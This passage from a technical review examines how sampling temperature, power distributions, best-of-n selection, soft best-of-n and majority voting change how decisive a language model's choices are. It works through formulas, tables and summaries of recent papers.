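Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to imitate the power distribution directly, which avoids the sampling problem. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best results of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond. On Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 (43.6% against 46.6%). The base Qwen model collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so the power distribution favours short answers. The approximate samplers seem to avoid this problem only because they don't fully match the power distribution.

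Zhou and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of the critique. They gave best-of-n, ranked by average log-probability, at least as many tokens as their own sampler. Their sampler still scored higher in all six comparisons when best-of-n used ordinary samples, and in five of six when it used low-temperature samples. This shows that their sampler is a better search method than choosing among finished answers, but it does not show that the sampler reaches the power distribution. They also did not compare it with Talwar and colleagues' search, which discards weak answers before they are finished.

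The evidence on α is mixed too. Karan and Du found that accuracy changed little once α reached 2, as the critique would predict, whereas Ji and colleagues found that values of 4 or 5 clearly beat 8. In theory α is the inverse temperature of a softmax over answers, but doubling it may not make the system's choices twice as sharp.

### Reinforcement learning and the limits of likelihood

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model could already give. Tomihari and Sato prove a precise version of this for one kind of reward. Developers often train a model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty of b times the KL divergence from the base model. The optimal solution is exponential tilting with β = 1/b. If the reward is the answer's log-probability under the base model, each answer's new probability is proportional to its base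 probability raised to the power 1 + 1/b. This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/b, so α = 4 corresponds to b = 1/3.

Training on correctness has a different ideal solution from sharpening, because it raises the probability of right answers even if they are unlikely under the base model. The two solutions agree only to the extent that likelier answers tend to be right. Karan and Du do report that GRPO's answers came overwhelmingly from the region that was already most probable under the base model. GRPO also lost its advantage over the base model when they allowed many attempts per problem, which suggests that it had narrowed the range of answers. However, Tomihari and Sato cite an experiment in which longer reinforcement learning kept its advantage even with many attempts, so the sharpening account probably doesn't cover all such training.

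As α rises, the average true reward provably changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and log-probability under the current power distribution. Sharpening therefore raises the average if more probable answers tend to be better and lowers it if they tend to be worse.

As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a model with random weights. The average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero. Even in a competent model, higher likelihood does not always mean higher accuracy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low-temperature sampling produced text with a higher average log-probability per token than power sampling (−0.061 versus −0.077) but solved fewer problems (68.3% versus 71.4%).

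### Adding value to the temperature rule

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, work out how best to sample when a verifier, such as a test suite, can check complete answers. They maximise the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, subject to two constraints. The sampler must keep a minimum amount of randomness, and its text must stay reasonably probable under the base model. The solution gives each complete answer w a probability proportional to

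(p(w) × exp(ηU(w)))^(1/T),

where U(w) is the verifier's score, η is how strongly the score counts, and T is a temperature. To apply the rule one token at a time, the sampler needs a number for each candidate token that summarises how promising its continuations are. The rule is optimal for these constraints, and different constraints would give a different rule.

Under the formula, lowering the temperature makes the system more decisive, but it makes the right answer more likely only when the verifier outweighs the base model's preference for a wrong one. Suppose there are only two answers, and the base model is ten times as likely to give the failing one as the passing one. Without the verifier term (η = 0), lowering T from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of the passing answer from 9% to 1%. With η = 3 and scores of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the same change raises it from 67% to 80%.

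When η = 0, the rule is the power distribution with α = 1/T. It takes the same form if an answer's score rises linearly with its average log-probability, because the verifier then adds no information beyond the model's own probabilities. In these cases, ordinary temperature sampling is close to optimal if every candidate token leaves about the same uncertainty over the text that follows.

The result is also relevant to engineers' habit of using higher temperatures when they can draw more samples. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that the best temperature rises with the number of samples, k, over much of the range, but their proof assumes that the required amount of randomness also rises with k in the way they propose. If the constraints are fixed, the best sampler is the same for every k.

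In practice nobody knows how promising each continuation is, so the researchers trained a small predictor to estimate it and applied the rule only at uncertain or structurally important points in a program. They tested this method with three models on 64 problems from each of two programming benchmarks, and it had the highest average score in 16 of 18 comparisons. The clearest gain was for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. The model solved 54.5% of the problems within five attempts, up from 36.7% with a tuned fixed temperature. On HumanEval the same model improved only from 46.2% to 47.6%, well within the variation between runs.

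### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

Sampling at a temperature of zero involves no random draw, so the same calculation on the same prompt always gives the same answer. Deployed systems often repeat neither the calculation nor the prompt exactly.

The calculation varies because computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Providers usually process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the model then continues from a different token. If the model's logits track value, near-ties are most common when the options are almost equally good.

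The prompt varies much more. An agent that faces the same decision twice will usually have a different date, conversation history or set of search results in its context, and users phrase the same question differently. Greedy decoding gives a fixed answer to each exact prompt, but the answer can differ between these prompts.

Buchanan and Foster measured a position bias in Qwen 3 (14B) worth about 2.2 percentage points of return, which is large enough that lowering the sampling temperature can make the model pick the better portfolio less often. If one portfolio returns one point more than the other and is listed first half the time, the measured slope and bias imply that at a temperature of 1 the model picks it 88% of the time when it comes first and 32% of the time when it comes second, or 60% overall. At temperature 0, with the same gap, the model always picks the first portfolio listed,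 so it picks the better one only 50% of the time. If the gap is three points, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 instead raises the overall rate from about 80% to 100%.

Temperature zero makes the model perfectly reliable only when the gap is larger than the bias. If the gap is smaller, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but which portfolio it picks depends entirely on the order of the portfolios in the prompt.

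## How much more decisive does picking the best of n samples make a choice?

Lowering the sampling temperature strengthens whatever preference a model already has, right or wrong. Best-of-n selection draws n candidates independently from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Because it adds a scorer, it can also correct a wrong preference.

To see how decisive best-of-n selection can be at best, suppose the scorer is noiseless, so each candidate's score equals its true value. Real scorers make errors, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that drawing more samples can then make the result worse if most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong.

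### Choosing between two actions

With only two actions, the effect has an exact formula. Let a be better than b by Δ, and let the base policy follow the softmax rule with inverse temperature β₀. Each draw is b with probability 1/(1 + exp(β₀Δ)). The system ends up with b only if all n draws are b, which has probability 1/(1 + exp(β₀Δ))ⁿ. Otherwise at least one draw is a, and the scorer picks it. Dividing the probability of a by the probability of b and taking the logarithm gives

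log-odds of the better action = ln((1 + exp(β₀Δ))ⁿ − 1).

With n = 1 the log-odds are β₀Δ, the ordinary softmax rule. When β₀Δ is large, the two ones in the formula hardly matter and the log-odds are about nβ₀Δ, as if selection had multiplied β₀ by n. When the gap Δ is tiny, exp(β₀Δ) is close to 1 and the log-odds are about n ln 2, however small the gap is.

A few samples are therefore enough to make the choice nearly certain, even when the gap is small. If β₀Δ = 0.1, the base policy takes the better action 52.5% of the time. The best of two samples is the better action 77% of the time, the best of four 95% and the best of eight 99.7%. The table shows results for other gaps when β₀ = 1. The implied β is the log-odds of the better action divided by the gap, the value an experimenter would infer from choices at that gap alone.

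| Value gap | Better action, one sample | Better action, best of 4 | Implied β, best of 4 | Implied β, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 93.9% | 273 | 1,117 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 94.9% | 29 | 119 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.5% | 5.2 | 21 |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.99% | 4.0 | 16 |

The implied β varies so much because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. A candidate that scores 0.01 higher wins as surely as one that scores 5 higher, so the size of the gap matters only through how often the base policy proposes each action. When the two actions are equal in value, each is chosen with probability 1/2, but as soon as one is better by any amount, its probability jumps to at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Near a gap of zero, best-of-n therefore looks like a chooser with an infinite β and a lapse rate of 1/2ⁿ, which is about 6% for n = 4. Unlike true lapses, these errors disappear as the gap grows.

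The same reasoning works when the base policy is biased. If a single draw is the better action with probability p, the best of n is the better action with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Qwen 3 (14B), for example, favours the first-listed portfolio. When one portfolio is better by one percentage point, picking the best of four samples with a noiseless scorer would raise the model's chance of choosing the better one from 88% to almost 100% when it is listed first, and from 32% to 79% when it is listed second.

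### Choosing among many answers

A language model can usually give far more than two answers, so it helps to treat scores as continuous. Let F(s) be the share of the base policy's answers that score s or less. The best of n answers scores s or less only if all n do, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. Differentiating this shows that best-of-n multiplies the base policy's density at score s by

n × F(s)ⁿ⁻¹.

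With n = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, while an answer of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely. These changes again depend only on the answer's rank, because F(s) is its percentile.

Rank also determines how often the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the base policy. Among n + 1 independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first n beats the last with probability n/(n + 1). That is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16, however the scores are distributed. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) that, in general, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1).

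The KL divergence from the base policy follows from the same formula. It is the average of ln(n × F(s)ⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. The percentile of the selected answer behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that number averages −1/n. The result is

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.61 for n = 100.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound for language models, though many researchers had treated it as exact. In their simplest counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when every answer has its own score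 and F is continuous and strictly increasing.

A language model has a finite set of possible answers, so it can't meet these conditions exactly. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long texts, where every particular wording is very unlikely, as long as n is not too large, but it can be far too high for a choice among a few actions. If a model writes out a long plan for one of two equally likely actions, selecting the best of 100 plans can move the distribution over texts by 3.6 units, but the distribution over actions by no more than 0.69.

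### Matching best-of-n to a temperature

We can assign best-of-n an effective β by finding the exponentially tilted distribution with the same mean score. This β depends heavily on how the base policy's scores are distributed.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n samples has an average score of n/(n + 1), which is 1/(n + 1) below the maximum. A strongly tilted uniform distribution has a mean about 1/β below the maximum. The two means match when β is about n + 1.

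If scores follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the mean by βσ² and leaves the spread unchanged. When n is large, the best of n draws is on average about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, so the β that gives the same average score is about √(2 ln n)/σ. This approximation overestimates β at practical sample sizes. For n = 100, it gives 3.03/σ, while the exact value is 2.51/σ.

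If scores follow an exponential distribution, the density falls by a factor of e for every additional s points. Tilting stretches this scale from s to s/(1 − βs), which requires β to be below 1/s. The best of n samples has an average score of s(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). The β that gives the same average is therefore (1/s) × (1 − 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)), which slowly approaches 1/s as n grows but never reaches it.

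The next table puts the three cases on a common scale by multiplying the matched β by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Samples (n) | Uniform scores | Gaussian scores | Exponential scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 29 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 289 | 3.2 | 0.87 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 samples makes the effective β ten times as large for uniform scores, 1.3 times as large for Gaussian scores and only 7% larger for exponential scores. A large improvement can still correspond to a small effective β, because even a weak tilt raises the mean score a lot when the upper tail is long. With 1,000 samples, the mean rises by 6.5 standard deviations for exponential scores, 3.2 for Gaussian scores and 1.7 for uniform scores.

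For Gaussian scores, best-of-n raises the mean score by nearly as much as any method can for the same KL divergence. Mroueh proves that when the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than Gaussian, no method of selection or training can raise the mean score by more than σ√(2 × KL divergence). The best of 100 has a KL divergence of 3.61, so the most it could gain is 2.69σ, and it gains 2.51σ.

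Even for one distribution and one value of n, the matched β is a kind of average, because the effect of best-of-n varies with the score. Tilting multiplies an answer's probability by a factor whose logarithm rises by β per point of score, at every score. Under best-of-n, that logarithm rises at a rate of (n − 1)f(s)/F(s), where f is the density of the base policy's scores and F is their cumulative distribution. For Gaussian scores and n = 16, this local β is 12 per standard deviation at the mean, 4.3 at one standard deviation above it, 0.8 at two and 0.07 at three.

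Best-of-16 thus strongly favors excellent answers over mediocre ones but barely favors the better of two excellent answers. It would pick the better one if it drew both, but it rarely does, and either usually wins when it appears without the other. When there are only two possible actions, a handful of samples usually includes both, so even a tiny gap between them decides the choice.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, identify the only case in which best-of-n matches a tilted distribution exactly and so has a single temperature. The logarithm of F, the cumulative distribution of scores, must rise linearly up to a maximum score, which means that scores are most common near the maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. The ratio of the density f to F is then constant, and the inverse temperature β grows in proportion to n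 − 1.

They also prove that the KL divergence per token between the two methods shrinks to zero as outputs become very long, provided the outputs' scores add up piece by piece. But the number of samples required grows exponentially with length. At a KL divergence of 0.1 per token, an output of 100 tokens would need about 22,000 samples, and one of 1,000 tokens would need e¹⁰⁰.

### Soft best-of-n

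Best-of-n ignores how much better one answer is than another, so it can shift a lot of probability to answers that are only slightly better. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% under the base policy and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. With ten samples, best-of-n picks the worst answer 6% of the time, the middle one 54% and the best one 40%. The tilted distribution with the same mean score has probabilities of 36%, 17% and 47%. Best-of-n puts over half its probability on the middle answer, which scores only a little higher than the worst, and it moves further from the base policy, with a KL divergence of 1.23 compared with 0.76.

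The paper's alternative, soft best-of-n, also draws n candidates but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0, every candidate is equally likely, so the method reproduces the base policy. As β grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If β is fixed and n grows, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution with that β.

The KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. For large β the numerator is about e^β/4, so each extra unit of β multiplies the number of samples needed for the same guarantee by about 2.7. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 370 samples for β = 5 and 55,000 for β = 10. These are worst-case figures, and many base policies need fewer.

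If the base policy is itself a softmax on the same values, the inverse temperatures add. The base policy gives the better of two actions log-odds of β₀Δ, and tilting with many samples raises them to (β₀ + β)Δ. For example, selection with β = 9 on a base policy with β₀ = 1 gives the system an inverse temperature of 10. It then takes an action that is better by 0.01 only 52.5% of the time, whereas ordinary best-of-n takes it 94% of the time with four samples.

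With fewer samples, soft best-of-n gives an inverse temperature a little below the sum β₀ + β. For small gaps between two actions, a first-order expansion gives β₀ + β(1 − 1/n), which in the example is 7.75 for n = 4 and 9.4 for n = 16.

Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, starts from a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for robots. The policy is trained to approximate a softmax over estimated action values, so selecting samples by those same values would add to its inverse temperature. To make the agent explore, Kobayashi instead selects by "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent's actions influence the state it reaches. The log-odds between two actions then have one term for the gap in value and another for the gap in empowerment.

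Soft best-of-n can make a robot's choices more or less decisive without changing the number of samples, which matters because the robot has to act on time. But β is hard to choose because the scale of empowerment varies with the robot's situation, so the same β can be mild in one state and extreme in another. To correct for this, Kobayashi divides each candidate's score by the average score of all the candidates.

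### Actions the base policy rarely proposes

Selection cannot choose an action that never appears among the samples. An action with base probability p appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is about 63% when n = 1/p and 95% when n = 3/p. The density formula gives the same limit, because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

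In the earlier example, an action has a base probability of one in a thousand and scores 0.01 higher than the alternative. Best-of-n raises its probability to 10% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. These probabilities would be the same if the action scored 10 points higher. Whether the action becomes likely depends on the number of samples under best-of-n, whereas under tilting it depends on whether the advantage is large enough to overcome the low starting probability.

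Having many options creates the same problem even without a bias. If one option is slightly better than 99 others and the base policy chooses almost evenly, the best of four samples is the top option only 4% of the time. It takes 100 samples to reach 63%.

Better sampling methods don't remove the limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the error of inference-time methods that sample from the base policy and score the results, including best-of-n and rejection sampling. The bound depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base policy gives to the answers a better policy would choose.

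Training on human preferences can drastically reduce coverage. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate the optimal result of such training when 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before. With a typical KL penalty of 0.1, the popular answer ends up with a probability of 99.9999%. Best-of-n would then need about a million samples to have a good chance of including the other answer, however highly the scorer rated it.

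### Why a higher sampling temperature can help

Raising the sampling temperature spreads probability more widely, which can make a rarely chosen action more likely to appear among the samples. Suppose a model that answers with a single token gives the right answer 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, that rises to 9%, and the chance that ten samples include the right answer rises from 10% to 62%. If the model already favours the right answer by 60% to 40%, the same change only does harm, lowering the right answer's share to 55%.

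Neither result depends on n. The probability that at least one of the n samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which always rises with p. So for a single task that an answer either passes or fails, the best temperature is the one that maximises p, however many samples the system draws. Jeong's *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) starts from this observation, which Slocum and colleagues had also made.

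On whole benchmarks, however, the best temperature often rises with n. Jeong cites a study of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, in which one version did best at a temperature of about 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100 attempts. This happens because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. With many attempts, the easy tasks are almost certain to succeed at any reasonable temperature, so the hard ones determine which temperature is best.

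One of Jeong's examples has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. At temperature t, between 0 and 1, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.60 − 0.30t on the easy tasks and 0.25 + 0.15t on the hard ones. The best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. Jeong proves that the best temperature can't fall as attempts increase if performance has a single peak as temperature varies and a higher temperature helps proportionally more on tasks with lower success rates.

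Without these conditions the trend can reverse. In another example, 80% of the tasks benefit so much from a higher temperature that the best setting for one attempt is 1. At that setting, an attempt at one of the other 20% succeeds only one time in ten. With more attempts, it becomes worth lowering the temperature to help those tasks, and the best setting falls to 0.72 with three attempts.

*CarBoN* (2025) offers a different explanation for why the best temperature rises with n. At a low temperature the samples are nearly identical, so drawing more of them is like buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number. The analogy is misleading for a pass-or-fail task, because the samples are independent at any temperature and repetition matters only through its effect on p. But it is partly right when scores are graded. Suppose scores are Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1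 at a low temperature, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25 at a higher one. The best of four samples then averages 1.03 at the low temperature and 0.79 at the higher one, but the best of 100 averages 2.51 at the low temperature and 2.63 at the higher one.

Raising the sampling temperature stops helping when the text becomes incoherent. Slocum and colleagues drew 128 answers from a seven-billion-parameter model for each of 200 problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Higher temperatures did worse than the standard setting with one sample, but moderately higher ones overtook it on the hardest problems as the number of samples grew. A temperature of 1.2 did badly almost everywhere. Training the model to vary its whole answers rather than single tokens worked better. On the hardest grade-school problems, the model trained this way needed 84 samples to match the standard model's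 result with 128.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured these effects in much finer detail, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. On nearly every question, either the model was right at temperature 0 and its success rate fell as the temperature rose, or it was wrong at 0 and its success rate rose to a single peak before falling.

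An extra sample helps most on questions with a success rate per sample of about 1/n. For n = 100, the gain is substantial only for success rates between about 0.16% and 3%, because 100 samples almost always include a correct answer to easier questions and rarely include one to harder questions. A developer can therefore choose the temperature to suit n without knowing how hard each question is. An ideal mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some value of n, but most of this advantage disappeared when a single temperature could change with n.

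### Measured curves

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that performance usually rises with n at a diminishing rate. How quickly the gains shrink should depend on the upper tail of the scores, and several recent measurements fit this.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) estimates the tail of a model's score distribution from a small number of samples and extrapolates to predict the best score at much larger n. It uses these predictions to decide which problems get more samples, and this method outperformed ordinary best-of-n with the same amount of computation.

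In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) compare selection to picking the best of a series of Gaussian draws. In their theory, the gain grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, and therefore roughly with √(ln n), until the scorer's limited training data caps it. They tested the cap by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model. Gains grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a relationship that explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

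*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) measured how closely the text selected by best-of-n overlapped with a reference text, for n between 1 and 30, in 15 combinations of writing task and reward model. The researchers calibrated the scale of a formula on an ideal scorer and measured how well each reward model tracked quality. With these inputs, the formula predicted how overlap changed with n, with an average error of 2.9%. In two combinations, overlap barely changed with n because the reward model's scores had almost no effective correlation with quality.

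Curves for the strongest models are less uniform. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured scores as models used more tokens, including through repeated attempts with feedback. The gains were substantial but varied sharply between benchmarks, and according to the paper, a weak gain may reflect its own set-up.

A benchmark curve is also an average over tasks, and may not match the curve for any single task. If half the tasks have a 50% success rate per sample and the other half 1%, the average rises smoothly from 26% with one sample to 55% with ten and 82% with 100. But with ten samples, the system already succeeds on 99.9% of the easier tasks and only 10% of the harder ones.

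## What does majority voting favour?

Unlike best-of-n selection, majority voting (also called self-consistency) doesn't need a scorer. It samples several answers to the same question and returns the most frequent one. Voting therefore makes a system more decisive in favour of the answer the model already gives most often, which may not be the most valuable one.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Wang and colleagues showed the model a few worked examples so that it would reason in writing before answering, then sampled 40 responses per question at a sampling temperature above zero so that the reasoning would vary. A simple program extracted the answer from each response, for instance the first number after "The answer is", and counted the answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems,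 this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%, without further training. Wang and colleagues suggested that sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different ones.

Counting final answers also avoids a problem that power distributions have with actions that can be worded in many ways. Voting counts all wordings of an action together, so the more likely action wins regardless of how many wordings it has.

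### The limit of many votes

As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability under the base policy, so the most probable answer (the mode) eventually wins every time. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts this with best-of-n, which it shows can benefit from any probability of sampling the right answer, however small.

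If a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples, one particular wrong answer in 45% and various rare answers in the rest, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. It wins 45% of the time with one vote, about 71% with 100 votes and 96% with 1,000. A perfect scorer choosing the best of five samples would be right 92% of the time.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimates the limit for 11 open-weight models, using at least 80 answers per problem from each. On AIME2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has a limit of 90.0%. More votes from that model would not raise the limit, but votes from other models can, because they may change which answer is most frequent. The best weighted mixture of models reached 93.3%, which is only one more problem solved.

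Changing the prompt can also move the mode. Qwen 3 (14B) is biased towards the first-listed portfolio. When a portfolio that is better by one percentage point is listed second, the model picks it only 32% of the time, so a majority of 101 votes on that prompt would almost never favour it. But if half the votes come from a prompt with the order reversed, about 60% of all votes go to the better portfolio, and a majority of 100 votes favours it about 99% of the time. Varying the prompt can cancel some of the bias, while repeating one prompt removes only random variation.

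Voting also suppresses actions that the base policy rarely proposes. An action with a probability of one in a thousand has almost no chance of winning a vote against a common alternative, however high its value. Given enough samples, best-of-n with a perfect scorer can still pick such an action if it is the better one.

### How quickly votes sharpen a choice

Take two options, and let the base policy choose the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β₀Δ)). When the gap is small, p is about 1/2 + β₀Δ/4. Out of k independent votes, the better option can then expect about kβ₀Δ/4 more than half, and the standard deviation of its count is about √k/2. Dividing the first number by the second gives

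P(the majority picks the better option) ≈ Φ(β₀Δ√k/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. At a gap of zero, this curve rises with Δ at a rate of β₀√k/(2√(2π)). A softmax curve rises at a rate of β/4. Setting the two equal gives the effective inverse temperature near a tie:

β ≈ β₀√(2k/π), or about 0.8β₀√k.

With 101 votes, β is about eight times β₀, and doubling that takes about 400 votes in total. The table compares the votes needed for 95% reliability with the samples that best-of-n would need with a perfect scorer.

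| β₀Δ | Better option, one sample | Votes needed for 95% | Samples needed with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | about 108,000 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 | 5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 11 | 3 |

If the gap in value between two options is one tenth the size, majority voting needs a hundred times as many votes to identify the better one, because the difference in how often they are sampled is also smaller. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer only needs the better option to appear at least once among the samples, because the scorer ranks options by value directly.

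The square-root rate applies only near a tie. If k is odd, the worse option wins only if it gets at least (k + 1)/2 votes. When the gap Δ is large, each vote goes to the worse option with a probability of about exp(−β₀Δ), so the log-odds of the better option rise by about β₀(k + 1)/2 for each extra unit of value. This is roughly half the rate for best-of-n with the same number of samples.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove a similar result for any number of options. If the probability of the right answer exceeds that of the next most probable answer by g, voting needs on the order of 1/g² samples, and best-of-n with a perfect scorer needs on the order of 1/g. The best-of-n figure is for the worst case, in which the right answer is rare. The comparison also assumes that the right answer is the most probable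 one. If it isn't, voting fails however many samples are drawn.

Because real scorers make mistakes, voting can work better than choosing the highest-scored answer. Komiyama and colleagues found that majority voting beat selection by reward models and by a language model judge when choosing among five GPT-OSS-20B answers to each AIME2025 problem.

### When votes help some questions and hurt others

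A benchmark average mixes questions on which the mode is right with questions on which it is wrong. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out the consequences for questions with two possible answers. If a single answer is right with probability q, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy on that question by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × (q(1 − q))ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1),

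where C counts the ways of choosing n + 1 votes out of 2n + 1. The last factor makes the change positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. The middle factor shrinks slowest when q is close to one half, so the nearly balanced questions keep changing after the others have settled.

Average accuracy can therefore change direction as votes are added. In one of Liu's example populations, single answers are right 80% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy rises from 60% with one vote to 63% with five, then falls back towards 60% as the majority becomes more consistently wrong on the harder questions. A developer also can't safely extrapolate from a short test, because Liu proves that, without further assumptions, J answers per question determine the average accuracy of up to J votes but not of larger numbers.

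Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested majority voting on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Going from one vote to 64 raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because the gains on the other questions were larger. Both models are small, and Llama with one vote is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it is not very surprising that their most common answer is wrong on most questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that, for GPT-4.1 nano and mini on GPQA, voting helped on easy questions but had no effect or did harm on hard ones.

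Voting only on the questions where it helps could improve accuracy and save computation. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how two very small models would perform with a perfect rule for deciding when to vote, which would require knowing the right answers. With this rule, the models would reach 109% to 174% of the accuracy of always taking five votes, using less than a third of the computation.

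Agreement among samples is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Bahuguna found that when at least three quarters of a model's answers agreed, the favoured answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Much stronger models also make consistent mistakes. Bahuguna cites a test by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. About 60% of their errors were highly consistent across rewordings of the question, so voting across reworded prompts would not have removed most of their errors.

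### Likelihood as the model's own score

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) treats voting as one case of sharpening, which moves probability towards responses that the model rates highly. This rating is called a self-reward. For majority voting, a response's self-reward is the total probability of all responses with the same final answer. The paper's main example uses a simpler self-reward, the log-probability of the complete response. The model generates several responses, and the one with the highest probability is selected.

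Majority voting can reveal a model's most probable response, which ordinary sampling does not, because finding that response is computationally hard in general, even though computing the probability of a given response is easy. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most probable response only if its probability is above one half.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested seven models: four of Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 models, Llama 3.2 (3B), Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The tasks were GSM8K, the harder MATH problems, true-or-false logic puzzles called ProntoQA, and college biology, physics and chemistry questions. The researchers drew 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1 and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random sample for every model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, each model improved on at least one task and each task improved for at least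 one model, but some combinations got worse. Most of the effect came from the first 10 or 20 samples. Majority voting and log-probability per token generally gave larger gains than total log-probability.

They also fine-tuned two models on the selected responses, so that a single sample would capture the benefit. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19% on MATH, 12% on ProntoQA and 2% on GSM8K, compared with the original model's greedy decoding. Mistral 7B gained 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of almost six points. These gains are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose combinations that had already done well at inference time and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

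Selection by likelihood works when the more probable responses to a question are more often right. It failed for Llama 3.2 on some tasks because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative. GPT-3.5 did worse on GSM8K because short responses have higher total probability, so selection favoured answers with too little reasoning.

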